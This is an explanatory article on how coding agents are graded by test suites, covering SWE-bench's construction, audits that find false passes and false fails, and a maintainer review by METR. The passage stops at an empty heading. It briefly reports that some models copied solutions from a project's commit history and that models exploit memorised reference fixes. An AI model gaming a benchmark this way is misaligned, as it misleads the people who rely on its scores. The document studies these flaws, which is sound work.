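# Grading coding agents beyond the test suite: dependencies, security and maintainability

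## How do tests grade an agent's patch, and what can they not see?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a software project's files and running commands. Given a task in ordinary words, such as a bug report, it returns a patch, which is the set of changes it made to the project's repository (the store of its source code and history). In a working project, a developer submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it, which means accepting the changes into the project. Researchers who compare agents over hundreds of tasks rarely have maintainers to read every patch, so they run tests instead. A test is a short piece of code that gives the program a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected one, and a set of tests is called a test suite.

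A patch can pass every test and still add a package the project doesn't need, show one customer another customer's data, or leave code that the next developer will struggle to change. Tests can miss these problems because of where the tests come from and what they compare.

### One grading run

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 tasks from real work on 12 popular Python projects, and later benchmarks adopted their grading method. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from GitHub and kept 11,407 candidates that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. They then split each pull request by file path. The changes to test files became tests hidden from the agent, and the remaining changes became the reference fix.

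Next, Jimenez and colleagues ran the hidden tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference fix added. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, used as evidence that a patch resolves the issue. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, used to check that a patch doesn't break something else. They dropped every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or failed to install or run. They also dropped candidates whose first run ended in certain naming errors, which suggested that the tests relied on a name introduced only in the reference fix. An agent could not be expected to guess that name.

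For each surviving task the agent gets the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from just before the reference fix. Once it has returned a patch, the grader takes over:

1. It resets the repository to the snapshot and activates an environment with the right Python version and packages.
2. It installs the project.
3. It adds the hidden tests.
4. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch file is malformed, the grader attempts a mechanical repair and tries once more.
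5. It runs the test files that the original pull request had touched and records the result of each test.
6. It looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in that record.

The task counts as resolved only if all of those tests passed. A test missing from the record counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. This protocol gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all receive the same verdict. An agent's benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

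The median task has a codebase of just under 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, and the task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. So a typical task has only one test to check that the new behaviour is right. The other 51 come from the test files that the original pull request touched, which may be a small part of the project's full suite.

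Later benchmarks changed the tasks more than the grading. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer descriptions and more reliable tests, and a Java counterpart that uses the same measure of success. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, other successors added more programming languages, issues with images, and feature requests. For Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, professional engineers built the environments and human experts rewrote the task descriptions. "Resolved" still means that the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass.

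### Why tests became the standard

A benchmark needs problems that are hard to solve and answers that are easy to verify. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding because answers can be verified by running unit tests. A test run takes machine time but no reviewer's time, and it is repeatable because the grader works from a fixed snapshot inside a container, a sealed copy of the operating system and packages. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide use of the resolved rate to this ease of reproducing results and comparing models.

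Test results are also harder to dispute than the alternatives. Contributors to the project wrote the SWE-bench tests for their own purposes, before any agent attempted the task. Human reviewers often disagree. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers validate patches, cites a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 of them. Comparing the agent's text with the reference fix would also take little effort, but there are many ways to write a correct fix. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed in their code from the developer's fix.

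Test results also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For coding tasks, the score can simply be whether the tests pass, so no human has to grade the attempts. The SWE-bench project offers a separate dataset, SWE-smith, for people who want to train their own agents. If the tests are the whole reward, a fault they miss lowers neither the model's leaderboard score nor its training reward, so a passing patch that adds an unnecessary package scores the same as one that doesn't.

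### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a web service where customers can look up their invoices. The task is to add the address `GET /invoices/{id}/pdf`, where `{id}` is the invoice number, so that customers can download an invoice as a PDF. There are two hidden tests. One logs in as the owner of an invoice, requests the PDF and checks that it shows the right total. The other requests an invoice that doesn't exist and checks for the code 404 ("not found"). The repository already contains a helper that produces PDFs.

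Four agents each submit a patch:

| Patch | What it does | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Uses the existing PDF helper, requires login and checks that the user owns the invoice | Pass |
| B | Behaves like A, but adds a new PDF package as a dependency and ignores the helper | Pass |
| C | Uses the helper and requires login, but never checks who owns the invoice | Pass |
| D | Behaves like A, but copies 80 lines of existing code into the handler, the function that answers the request | Pass |

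Pass-to-pass tests do not help to separate them. The address did not exist before the task, so no earlier test requests it.

Patch B passes only if the grader installs whatever packages the patch declares, which this example assumes. The original SWE-bench procedure installs the project before applying the agent's patch, so a newly declared package would be missing unless the environment already contained it. Without the package, Patch B would crash and fail. That result would be right only by luck, because the same grader would also fail a patch that had good reason to add a package.

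### Where a passing suite falls short

Each test pairs an input *x* with a set *E* of outcomes that the test accepts. A patch *p* passes the suite if *p(x)* lies in *E* for every pair. For *p* to behave correctly, *p(x)* must lie within what the requirements allow for every input that anyone might send, including people who mean harm. The suite is finite, and the range of possible inputs is, for practical purposes, not. As Wu and colleagues put it, a finite suite samples only part of the domain over which a patch has to work. A maintainer also cares about matters that no input reveals. A suite can therefore miss:

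- (a) required behaviour that no test exercises;
- (b) forbidden behaviour that appears only when someone misuses the program;
- (c) properties that are not behaviour at all, such as the structure of the code, its dependencies and its scope, meaning which files and lines the patch changes compared with what the task requires.

Suppose some of the company's invoices carry a discount. Neither hidden test requests a discounted invoice, so a patch that prints the undiscounted total would pass. The remedy for an untested requirement like this is more tests of the same sort, but how much they help depends on what they check as well as how many there are. Wu and colleagues note that a test can execute a changed line without checking what the line affects, so running every line of a patch is weak evidence that the tests would have caught a wrong result.

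Patch C shows why catching misuse requires a different kind of test. The patch lets any logged-in customer download a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the address. A test that logs in as the invoice's owner gets the correct PDF whether or not the ownership check exists, so adding more tests like it would not reveal the flaw. The test that catches it logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and checks that the request is refused. This test is easy to write, but somebody has to think of the abuse first, and the task description never mentioned it.

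No test that looks only at behaviour can distinguish patch D from patch A, because both answer every request in exactly the same way. The same is true of patch B if the new package draws an equivalent PDF. A grader could write a script that fails whenever the list of dependencies changes, and could launch it with the same command as the tests. But that script would be a simple form of static analysis, because it examines the project's text without running the service. Sun and colleagues name duplicated logic and unnecessary complexity among the faults that a passing patch may still introduce.

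When a patch is graded, tests can't detect structural faults that don't yet affect behaviour, but those faults can cause bugs later. If a developer corrects a tax rule in the original 80 lines and overlooks the copy, the PDFs will show wrong totals.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a patch that the grader accepts but should reject, and a false fail is one that it rejects but should accept. Patch C is a false pass by any reasonable standard. Whether patches B and D are false passes depends on how strict the project is about new dependencies and repeated code. Some maintainers would merge patch D and tidy it up afterwards.

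A behavioural false pass happens when the suite lacks the revealing input, or when the set *E* is so wide that it includes a wrong outcome. A false fail happens when *E* is too narrow. If the invoice test looked for the exact text "Total: 120.00", it would reject a correct patch that printed "Total due: 120.00". Tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix are prone to false fails, since they may check for details of that fix that are not in the task description. Wu and colleagues describe such tests as rewarding resemblance to a reference that the agent has not seen.

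If a patch must pass every test, adding tests can remove false passes but never false fails, because a patch that already fails will still be rejected. A badly written test can also add a false fail by rejecting a good patch. Anyone who makes a benchmark's suite stricter therefore has to check how many good patches the new tests reject as well as how many bad ones they catch.

### The precedent in automated program repair

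Software researchers ran into these problems before language models wrote patches. Automated program repair is the study of tools that fix faulty code, and for many early tools "fixed" meant that the tests passed. GenProg, one of the best known, made random edits by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It ran the tests on each variant and used a weighted count of the passes to choose which variants to develop further. It also used the tests to judge the final patch. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that the field seldom asked in those years whether a patch did what the developers intended. Researchers now call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" and keep "correct" for one that repairs the fault.

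Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the 414 patches with which GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 defects. Of these patches, 304 gave wrong output on at least one input from the test suite that was supposed to have checked them. Another 105 passed the suite but were wrong. The remaining five were correct and covered two defects.

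The 304 came from faults in the grader. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the script that tested each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP could also crash the script, and the grader counted the crash as a success. Someone has to check that recorded passes are real before asking whether a test suite is good enough.

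Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Often one test showed a safety check firing when it should not, and no test required the check to fire when it should, so deleting the check passed the suite. In libtiff, this reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code, a real precedent for patch C. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for at least as many defects as GenProg or either of the other two systems they examined. When they reran GenProg with a repaired grader and stronger tests, it produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests it produced none, so better tests exposed the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones.

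In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*. They took 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a first programming course. Each program had two independently developed test suites, so the researchers could give one to the repair tool and hold the other back. The median GenProg patch passed every test the tool had been given and 75% of the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting the training examples but doing worse on new ones. Suites that covered more behaviour reduced overfitting. Students who fixed their own programs also overfitted. However, the instructor's solutions to these exercises were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about large projects.

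*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) also found clearly incorrect patches in Java programs and attributed them partly to weak tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined all the patches that two later tools could have produced. It found that there was typically no more than one correct patch per defect, and that wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. A tool that stops at the first passing patch will therefore usually stop at a wrong one, unless it has other information to guide it.

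GenProg's figures don't predict how today's agents will perform. GenProg shuffled statements at random, while a language model starts from the issue text and extensive knowledge of how people write code. GenProg could also run the tests used to grade its patches, whereas SWE-bench hides its grading tests from agents. But the reliability of a pass matters more now because far more patches pass. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, while the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6% in May 2026, according to Sun and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but passing has plainly become the normal outcome. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that newly generated tests revealed behaviour different from the reference fix in 29.6% of agents' passing SWE-bench patches, though such a difference doesn't always mean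 the patch is wrong.

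## How often do tests pass wrong patches and fail right ones?

Audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that between about one in ten and one in five patches that pass the tests don't do what the task requires. The estimates differ mainly because the auditors searched for wrong behaviour in different ways and set different standards for calling a patch wrong. Tests can also reject working patches, and engineers working for OpenAI found such tests in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The next section covers whether maintainers would merge the patches that do work, a question the research organisation METR has put to them.

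### Running the tests a project already has

The easiest audit needs no new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* reran passing patches against every test file in the repository. Three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) produced 877 passing patches on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. They ran each such test 20 more times with the reference fix to discard flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, and ignored tests of coding conventions such as trailing whitespace.

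On average, 7.8% of the passing patches broke something that an existing test could have caught. Removing these patches lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. In one Django task about an older format for session data, CodeStory's patch passed the graded tests but failed a test of the function that decodes that format, apparently because the function and the format no longer matched.

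Grading can also go wrong when test logs are misread. SWE-bench uses hand-written text patterns to extract each test's name and result from a log. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that these patterns failed when a log entry ran over two lines. For one Django task, the benchmark's list of required tests included "Regression for #9362", a line of description that had been mistaken for a test name. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After the researchers fixed the log reader, 79 patches that had counted as passing on Verified turned out to have failed.

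### Asking a language model for more tests

UTBoost also generates tests, by giving GPT-4o the issue text, the original tests and an outline of the codebase. The model picks the three files most likely to need new tests, narrows these to specific functions and then lines, and writes tests to go there. Yu and colleagues sampled 61 outputs per task at several levels of randomness, because the more random settings exposed gaps that the others missed. They ran the new tests on the reference fix and on every agent patch that had passed. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

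For example, a task from seaborn, a Python charting library, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test left out values in both *x* and *y*, while the generated test left out a value only in *x*. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed the generated one.

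Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 92 (15.7%) of the 584 agent patches that had previously passed on those tasks. That rate covers only these 26 tasks, not the whole benchmark. Together, the new tests and the repaired log reader exposed 169 wrong patches on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent.

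These corrections are small and probably understate the problem. UTBoost can assess a task only if some agent has already passed it, and its procedure doesn't direct the model towards code that the existing tests never run. Still, 93 professional developers had vetted the Verified tasks before release and missed all 26 gaps. People find it hard to notice a missing test, even when they are looking for faults in the tests.

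### Comparing a patch's behaviour with the reference fix

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing what they do. PatchDiff, the tool that produced the 29.6% figure at the end of the previous section, searches for an input on which an agent's patch and the reference fix behave differently:

1. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls that leads from each test to the changed code.
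2. In each chain it selects the first function that belongs to the program itself. Developers already test this function directly, so they usually have definite expectations of it.
3. It keeps up to ten of these functions, preferring those that reach the changed code in the fewest calls.
4. It gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and example call chains, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
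5. If a test fails on both versions, the model gets two chances to repair it.
6. It runs each remaining test 20 times on each version, and keeps the test only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

The researchers judged by hand 77 of the 260 patches for which PatchDiff had found a difference. They concluded that 22 were wrong and four were right, but they could not tell whether the other 51 (66.2% of the sample) were correct.

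One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even if the coordinates were real numbers. The reference fix corrected the faulty check, while CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff generated a test that created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference version rejected and the patched version accepted. The patch had stopped the error without fixing its cause, as do some security patches that only prevent a crash. It is fair to call this patch wrong because rejecting imaginary coordinates was established behaviour and the issue gave no reason to remove it.

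A task from the plotting library Matplotlib is harder to judge. Saving a figure crashed because the figure held a reference to an object that could not be saved. The agent's patch removed that reference before saving and did not restore it on loading. The reference solution kept the object accessible after loading. The issue did not specify which result users needed, so the researchers could not call the patch right or wrong.

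In the notation of the previous section, a test copied from the behaviour of the reference fix *r* accepts only the outcome *r(x)*. The requirements may allow several outcomes for the same input, so a patch that returns something else is wrong only if the requirements don't allow its outcome. A right patch can differ from the reference fix because the requirements leave a detail open, as in the Matplotlib task, because no caller should send that input and so no particular behaviour is required, or because the reference fix contains an extra change unrelated to the issue. Of the four right patches in the sample, two differed for each of these last two reasons. Wu and colleagues conclude that a difference is strongest as evidence when the input is legitimate and the expected outcome follows from the requirement. Otherwise it gives a reviewer a specific question to investigate.

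The researchers extrapolated from the sample, added wrong patches that only the full developer suite had caught, and estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. That would inflate the three agents' scores by about six points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong; counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Judging more patches would do little to narrow this range, since most of it comes from task descriptions that leave unclear what the program should do.

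### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Boxi Yu, who led the UTBoost study, also led *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit that looked for weaknesses in the tests. The researchers first gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and asked it for more tests that covered unusual cases. In a second prompt, they told the model to relax any test that was tied too closely to the reference fix, such as one that required the exact wording of an error message.

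Yu and colleagues then looked for relevant code that the tests never ran. They used program slicing, which starts from the lines that the reference fix changed and finds the lines that affect them or are affected by them. It does this by following how values move through the code and which conditions decide whether a line runs. They limited the search to the function or class containing the change, because tracing a whole program would take too much computation. A coverage tool recorded which of these lines the tests executed, and the model wrote further tests for the rest.

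Running a line doesn't check its result, so the second stage used mutation testing. In its traditional form, a tool plants small faults in a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and checks whether the tests notice. Yu and colleagues had the model write more deceptive faults:

1. The model alters the reference fix so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. The result is called a mutant.
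2. Three language models vote on whether the mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves in the same way as the reference fix.
3. If a mutant behaves differently and still passes all the tests written so far, the tests have a gap. The model writes a new test that the reference fix passes and the mutant fails.
4. If a mutant behaves in the same way but fails, some test is too strict, and the model loosens it.

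In the invoice example, a patch that prints the undiscounted total could be a mutant, and it would lead the model to add a test with a discounted invoice.

Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. At least one previously passing patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105.

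Some of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. In Django's administration pages, the "Save as new" button creates a copy of a record, so the issue asked for it to appear for users with permission to add records. One agent's patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records. No original test used an account that could add records but not change them.

Most of the effect came from the simplest step. GPT-5's first batch of tests, before slicing or mutation, affected 190 tasks and lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding the tests for unexecuted lines increased the drop only to 11.3 points, while adding the mutants, which are wrong patches that the tests had accepted, increased it to 14.6.

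The paper describes all 2,184 rejected patches as semantically incorrect, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, but they examined only 100 of the rejected patches, to sort them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories. They had no category for patches that were actually correct. The PatchDiff researchers, who allowed themselves the answer "uncertain", used it for two-thirds of their sample.

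At least one of the paper's examples is debatable. The strengthened tests rejected 25 patches for a Django task because the patches failed when the database password was a number instead of text. According to the paper's summary, the issue asked for a new way to pass the password to another program and didn't mention numeric passwords. The 19.8% is best read as the share of passing patches that stricter tests reject, and the share that is provably wrong is probably lower.

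A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the best agent then scored 45.9%. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Right patches that fail

Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which came from a pool of 1,699. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of them, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

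Tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of the reference fix that the description never mentioned. One task asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference fix had introduced. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name crashes the tests before they can check anything. (SWE-bench's original filter for naming errors was meant to remove such tasks.)

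Another 18.8% had tests that checked for behaviour outside the task. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three separate issues in one function. The benchmark's description covered only the third, but the tests covered all three, so agents often fixed the described issue and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% comes from 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are likely to be concentrated in those tasks, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, have unfair tests. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score an agent could honestly earn would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

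Some models have learned details of the reference fixes, because these are public and appear in training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An unfairly strict test therefore favours a model that has memorised the reference fix over one that works out an equally good solution.

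OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that advice in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the 731 public tasks and picked out 286 as suspect. Agents with access to each project then investigated those tasks several times over, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task, and this route produced 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It sorts the faults into four categories:

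- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the description doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task description called for a single space, but the hidden test accepted only two spaces, so an agent that followed the description would fail.

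Only low-coverage tests produce false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the supervised agents chose it in 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. The true figure could be above 9.4%, because Yu and colleagues exposed many gaps by generating tests and running them.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the first filter had let through, so any faults in those tasks would add to the total. The filter's analysis may also have influenced the engineers, although they formed a view of each task before reading the analysis. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes an informal account of an audit of the whole set. The audit estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, which is roughly compatible with OpenAI's figure because a broken task can still be solvable.

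Scores on the benchmark show that agents can pass many of the broken tasks. The best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Thin tests, lucky guesses or prior exposure to the fix could explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, its record of past changes.

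### Tightening and loosening a test

SWE-ABS shows how stricter tests can fail correct patches. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference fix displayed the data safely but also cut the text to 42 characters. The issue didn't require that limit, and the function's default was 240. One of the generated tests checked that the text was no longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected any patch that solved the problem and kept the default.

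Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, even though their procedure included two steps for removing them. They corrected those tests by hand before calculating the headline results. Leaving the 53 tasks out of the strengthening instead reduced the number of patches the new tests rejected from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average drop from 14.6 points to 11.2. They report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is a share of tasks and doesn't measure what proportion of right patches the faulty tests would have rejected.

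Loosening a test can make it pass wrong patches. If the invoice test accepts any page containing "120.00" instead of requiring the exact text "Total: 120.00", it also passes a patch that gets the total wrong but prints 120.00 as the price of a single item. A better test would accept any reasonable label and check the amount next to it, but it takes more work to write.

Part of the conflict disappears if the description states everything that the tests enforce. If it tells the agent to print "Total:", the tests can fairly fail a patch that prints something else. But the more details the description includes, the less the agent has to work out, and the less the task resembles an ordinary bug report. Graders can also adapt the tests to each solution, an approach discussed later with the review methods. In either case, measuring false fails requires right patches written differently from the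 reference fix, since the reference fix passes by design.

### What the errors do to a score

Let *q* be the share of an agent's patches that are right, *f* the share of right patches that fail, and *a* the share of wrong patches that pass. The agent's reported score is then

*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

Suppose half the patches are right, 5% of the right ones fail the tests and 20% of the wrong ones pass. Right patches add 50% × 95% = 47.5% to the agent's score and wrong ones add 50% × 20% = 10%, so the agent scores 57.5% although it solved only 50% of the tasks. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the score changes as they vary.

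| Case | *q* | *f* | *a* | Reported score | Wrong patches among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 57.5% | 17.4% |
| Tightened tests | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| Equal error rates | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Better agent, original tests | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |

With equal error rates, the score is exactly right even though the grader misjudges one patch in five. That might be acceptable if only the average matters, but an accurate average doesn't help in training, where each verdict rewards or penalises a particular patch.

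Audits normally report the last column of the table, which is easy to confuse with *a*, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. To find *a*, an auditor also needs to know how many wrong patches the tests caught. If the SWE-ABS tests rejected only wrong patches and the original tests rejected no right ones, then 37.8% of the top agent's patches were wrong, including 16.6% that had passed the original tests. Dividing 16.6 by 37.8 puts *a* at about 44%. The same calculation with the PatchDiff estimate gives about 13% for its three agents. The 20% in the example is therefore plausible, but the real value is very uncertain.

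The error rates also vary between agents. In the SWE-ABS audit, the scores of the 30 agents dropped by between 10.6 and 18.4 points. If a second agent solved only 48% of the tasks, but 30% of its wrong patches passed, it would score 61.2% on the original tests and rank above the agent that solved 50%.

With *f* and *a* fixed, which error is more common depends on how good the agent is. False passes outnumber false fails while *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *f*), which is 80% for the original tests in the example. Above that point, so few patches are wrong that false fails outnumber false passes, and the tests understate the agent's ability, as they do for the better agent in the table.

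## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

Maintainers would often reject patches that pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three Python projects reviewed agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR estimates that they would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment is large because the same maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

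### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from runs that the research institute Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

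METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue, and mixed in 47 reference fixes. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable. They reviewed several patches for the same issue, so METR checked whether they became harsher or more lenient with repetition, and found no sign of either. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged or recognise a model's style.

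The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The 265 is the sum of the per-model counts in METR's appendix (30, 51, 60, 61 and 63). Some coverage, including AttractivePenguin's blog post *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, wrongly reports that all 296 had passed.

METR's main results count every patch that fails the tests as one that a maintainer would reject, and METR used those 31 patches to check this assumption. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not pick the patches at random, and OpenAI's engineers found many unfair tests in the benchmark, so the assumption may lower the agents' scores a little more than the check suggests.

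### Why METR divides by 68%

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the reference fixes. METR treats this as the score of a perfect contributor and divides every agent's merge rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. METR does not adjust the test scores, because all the reference fixes pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the test score averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the merge rate, with a standard error (the likely size of the sampling error) of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The "roughly half" follows from these figures. The agents passed the tests on about 56% of attempts, so the 34.9-point gap implies a raw merge rate of about 21%. The maintainers therefore accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches, and dividing by 0.68 raises this to about 55%.

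The division rests on an assumption about how maintainers err. Let *m* be the share of an agent's patches that deserve merging, *s* the chance that a maintainer accepts a patch that deserves it, and *e* the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't. The raw merge rate is then

*ms* + (1 − *m*)*e*.

Dividing the raw rate by 68% gives *m* if *s* is 68% and *e* is zero. If maintainers also accept one poor patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% means that only 41% of the patches deserve merging, so the adjusted score of 50% is too high. But if some maintainers recognised the reference fixes and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

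The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 18 points at the low end of that range and 30 points at the high end, so there is a gap either way.

Minor objections alone can't explain why the agents scored lower with maintainers than on the tests. Many of the rejected reference fixes do seem to have been turned down for minor reasons, since maintainers rated the reference fixes as 90% of the way to a mergeable patch on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or more. So METR tried a more lenient standard, counting an agent's patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

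The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether a larger gap came from a stricter project or a stricter reviewer. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so the study also doesn't show how often maintainers of the same project would agree.

### Why the maintainers said no

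METR asked for one main reason per rejection and offered three:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

All three occurred. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to problems with core functionality. These are the behavioural false passes described in the previous section, but here people found them by reading the code. The maintainers could not run the project's tests, so some of their functional objections may be mistaken.

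The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus gained little in merge rate over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. A leaderboard based on tests would show Claude 4 Opus as a clear improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would miss most of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains.

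### What the study leaves open

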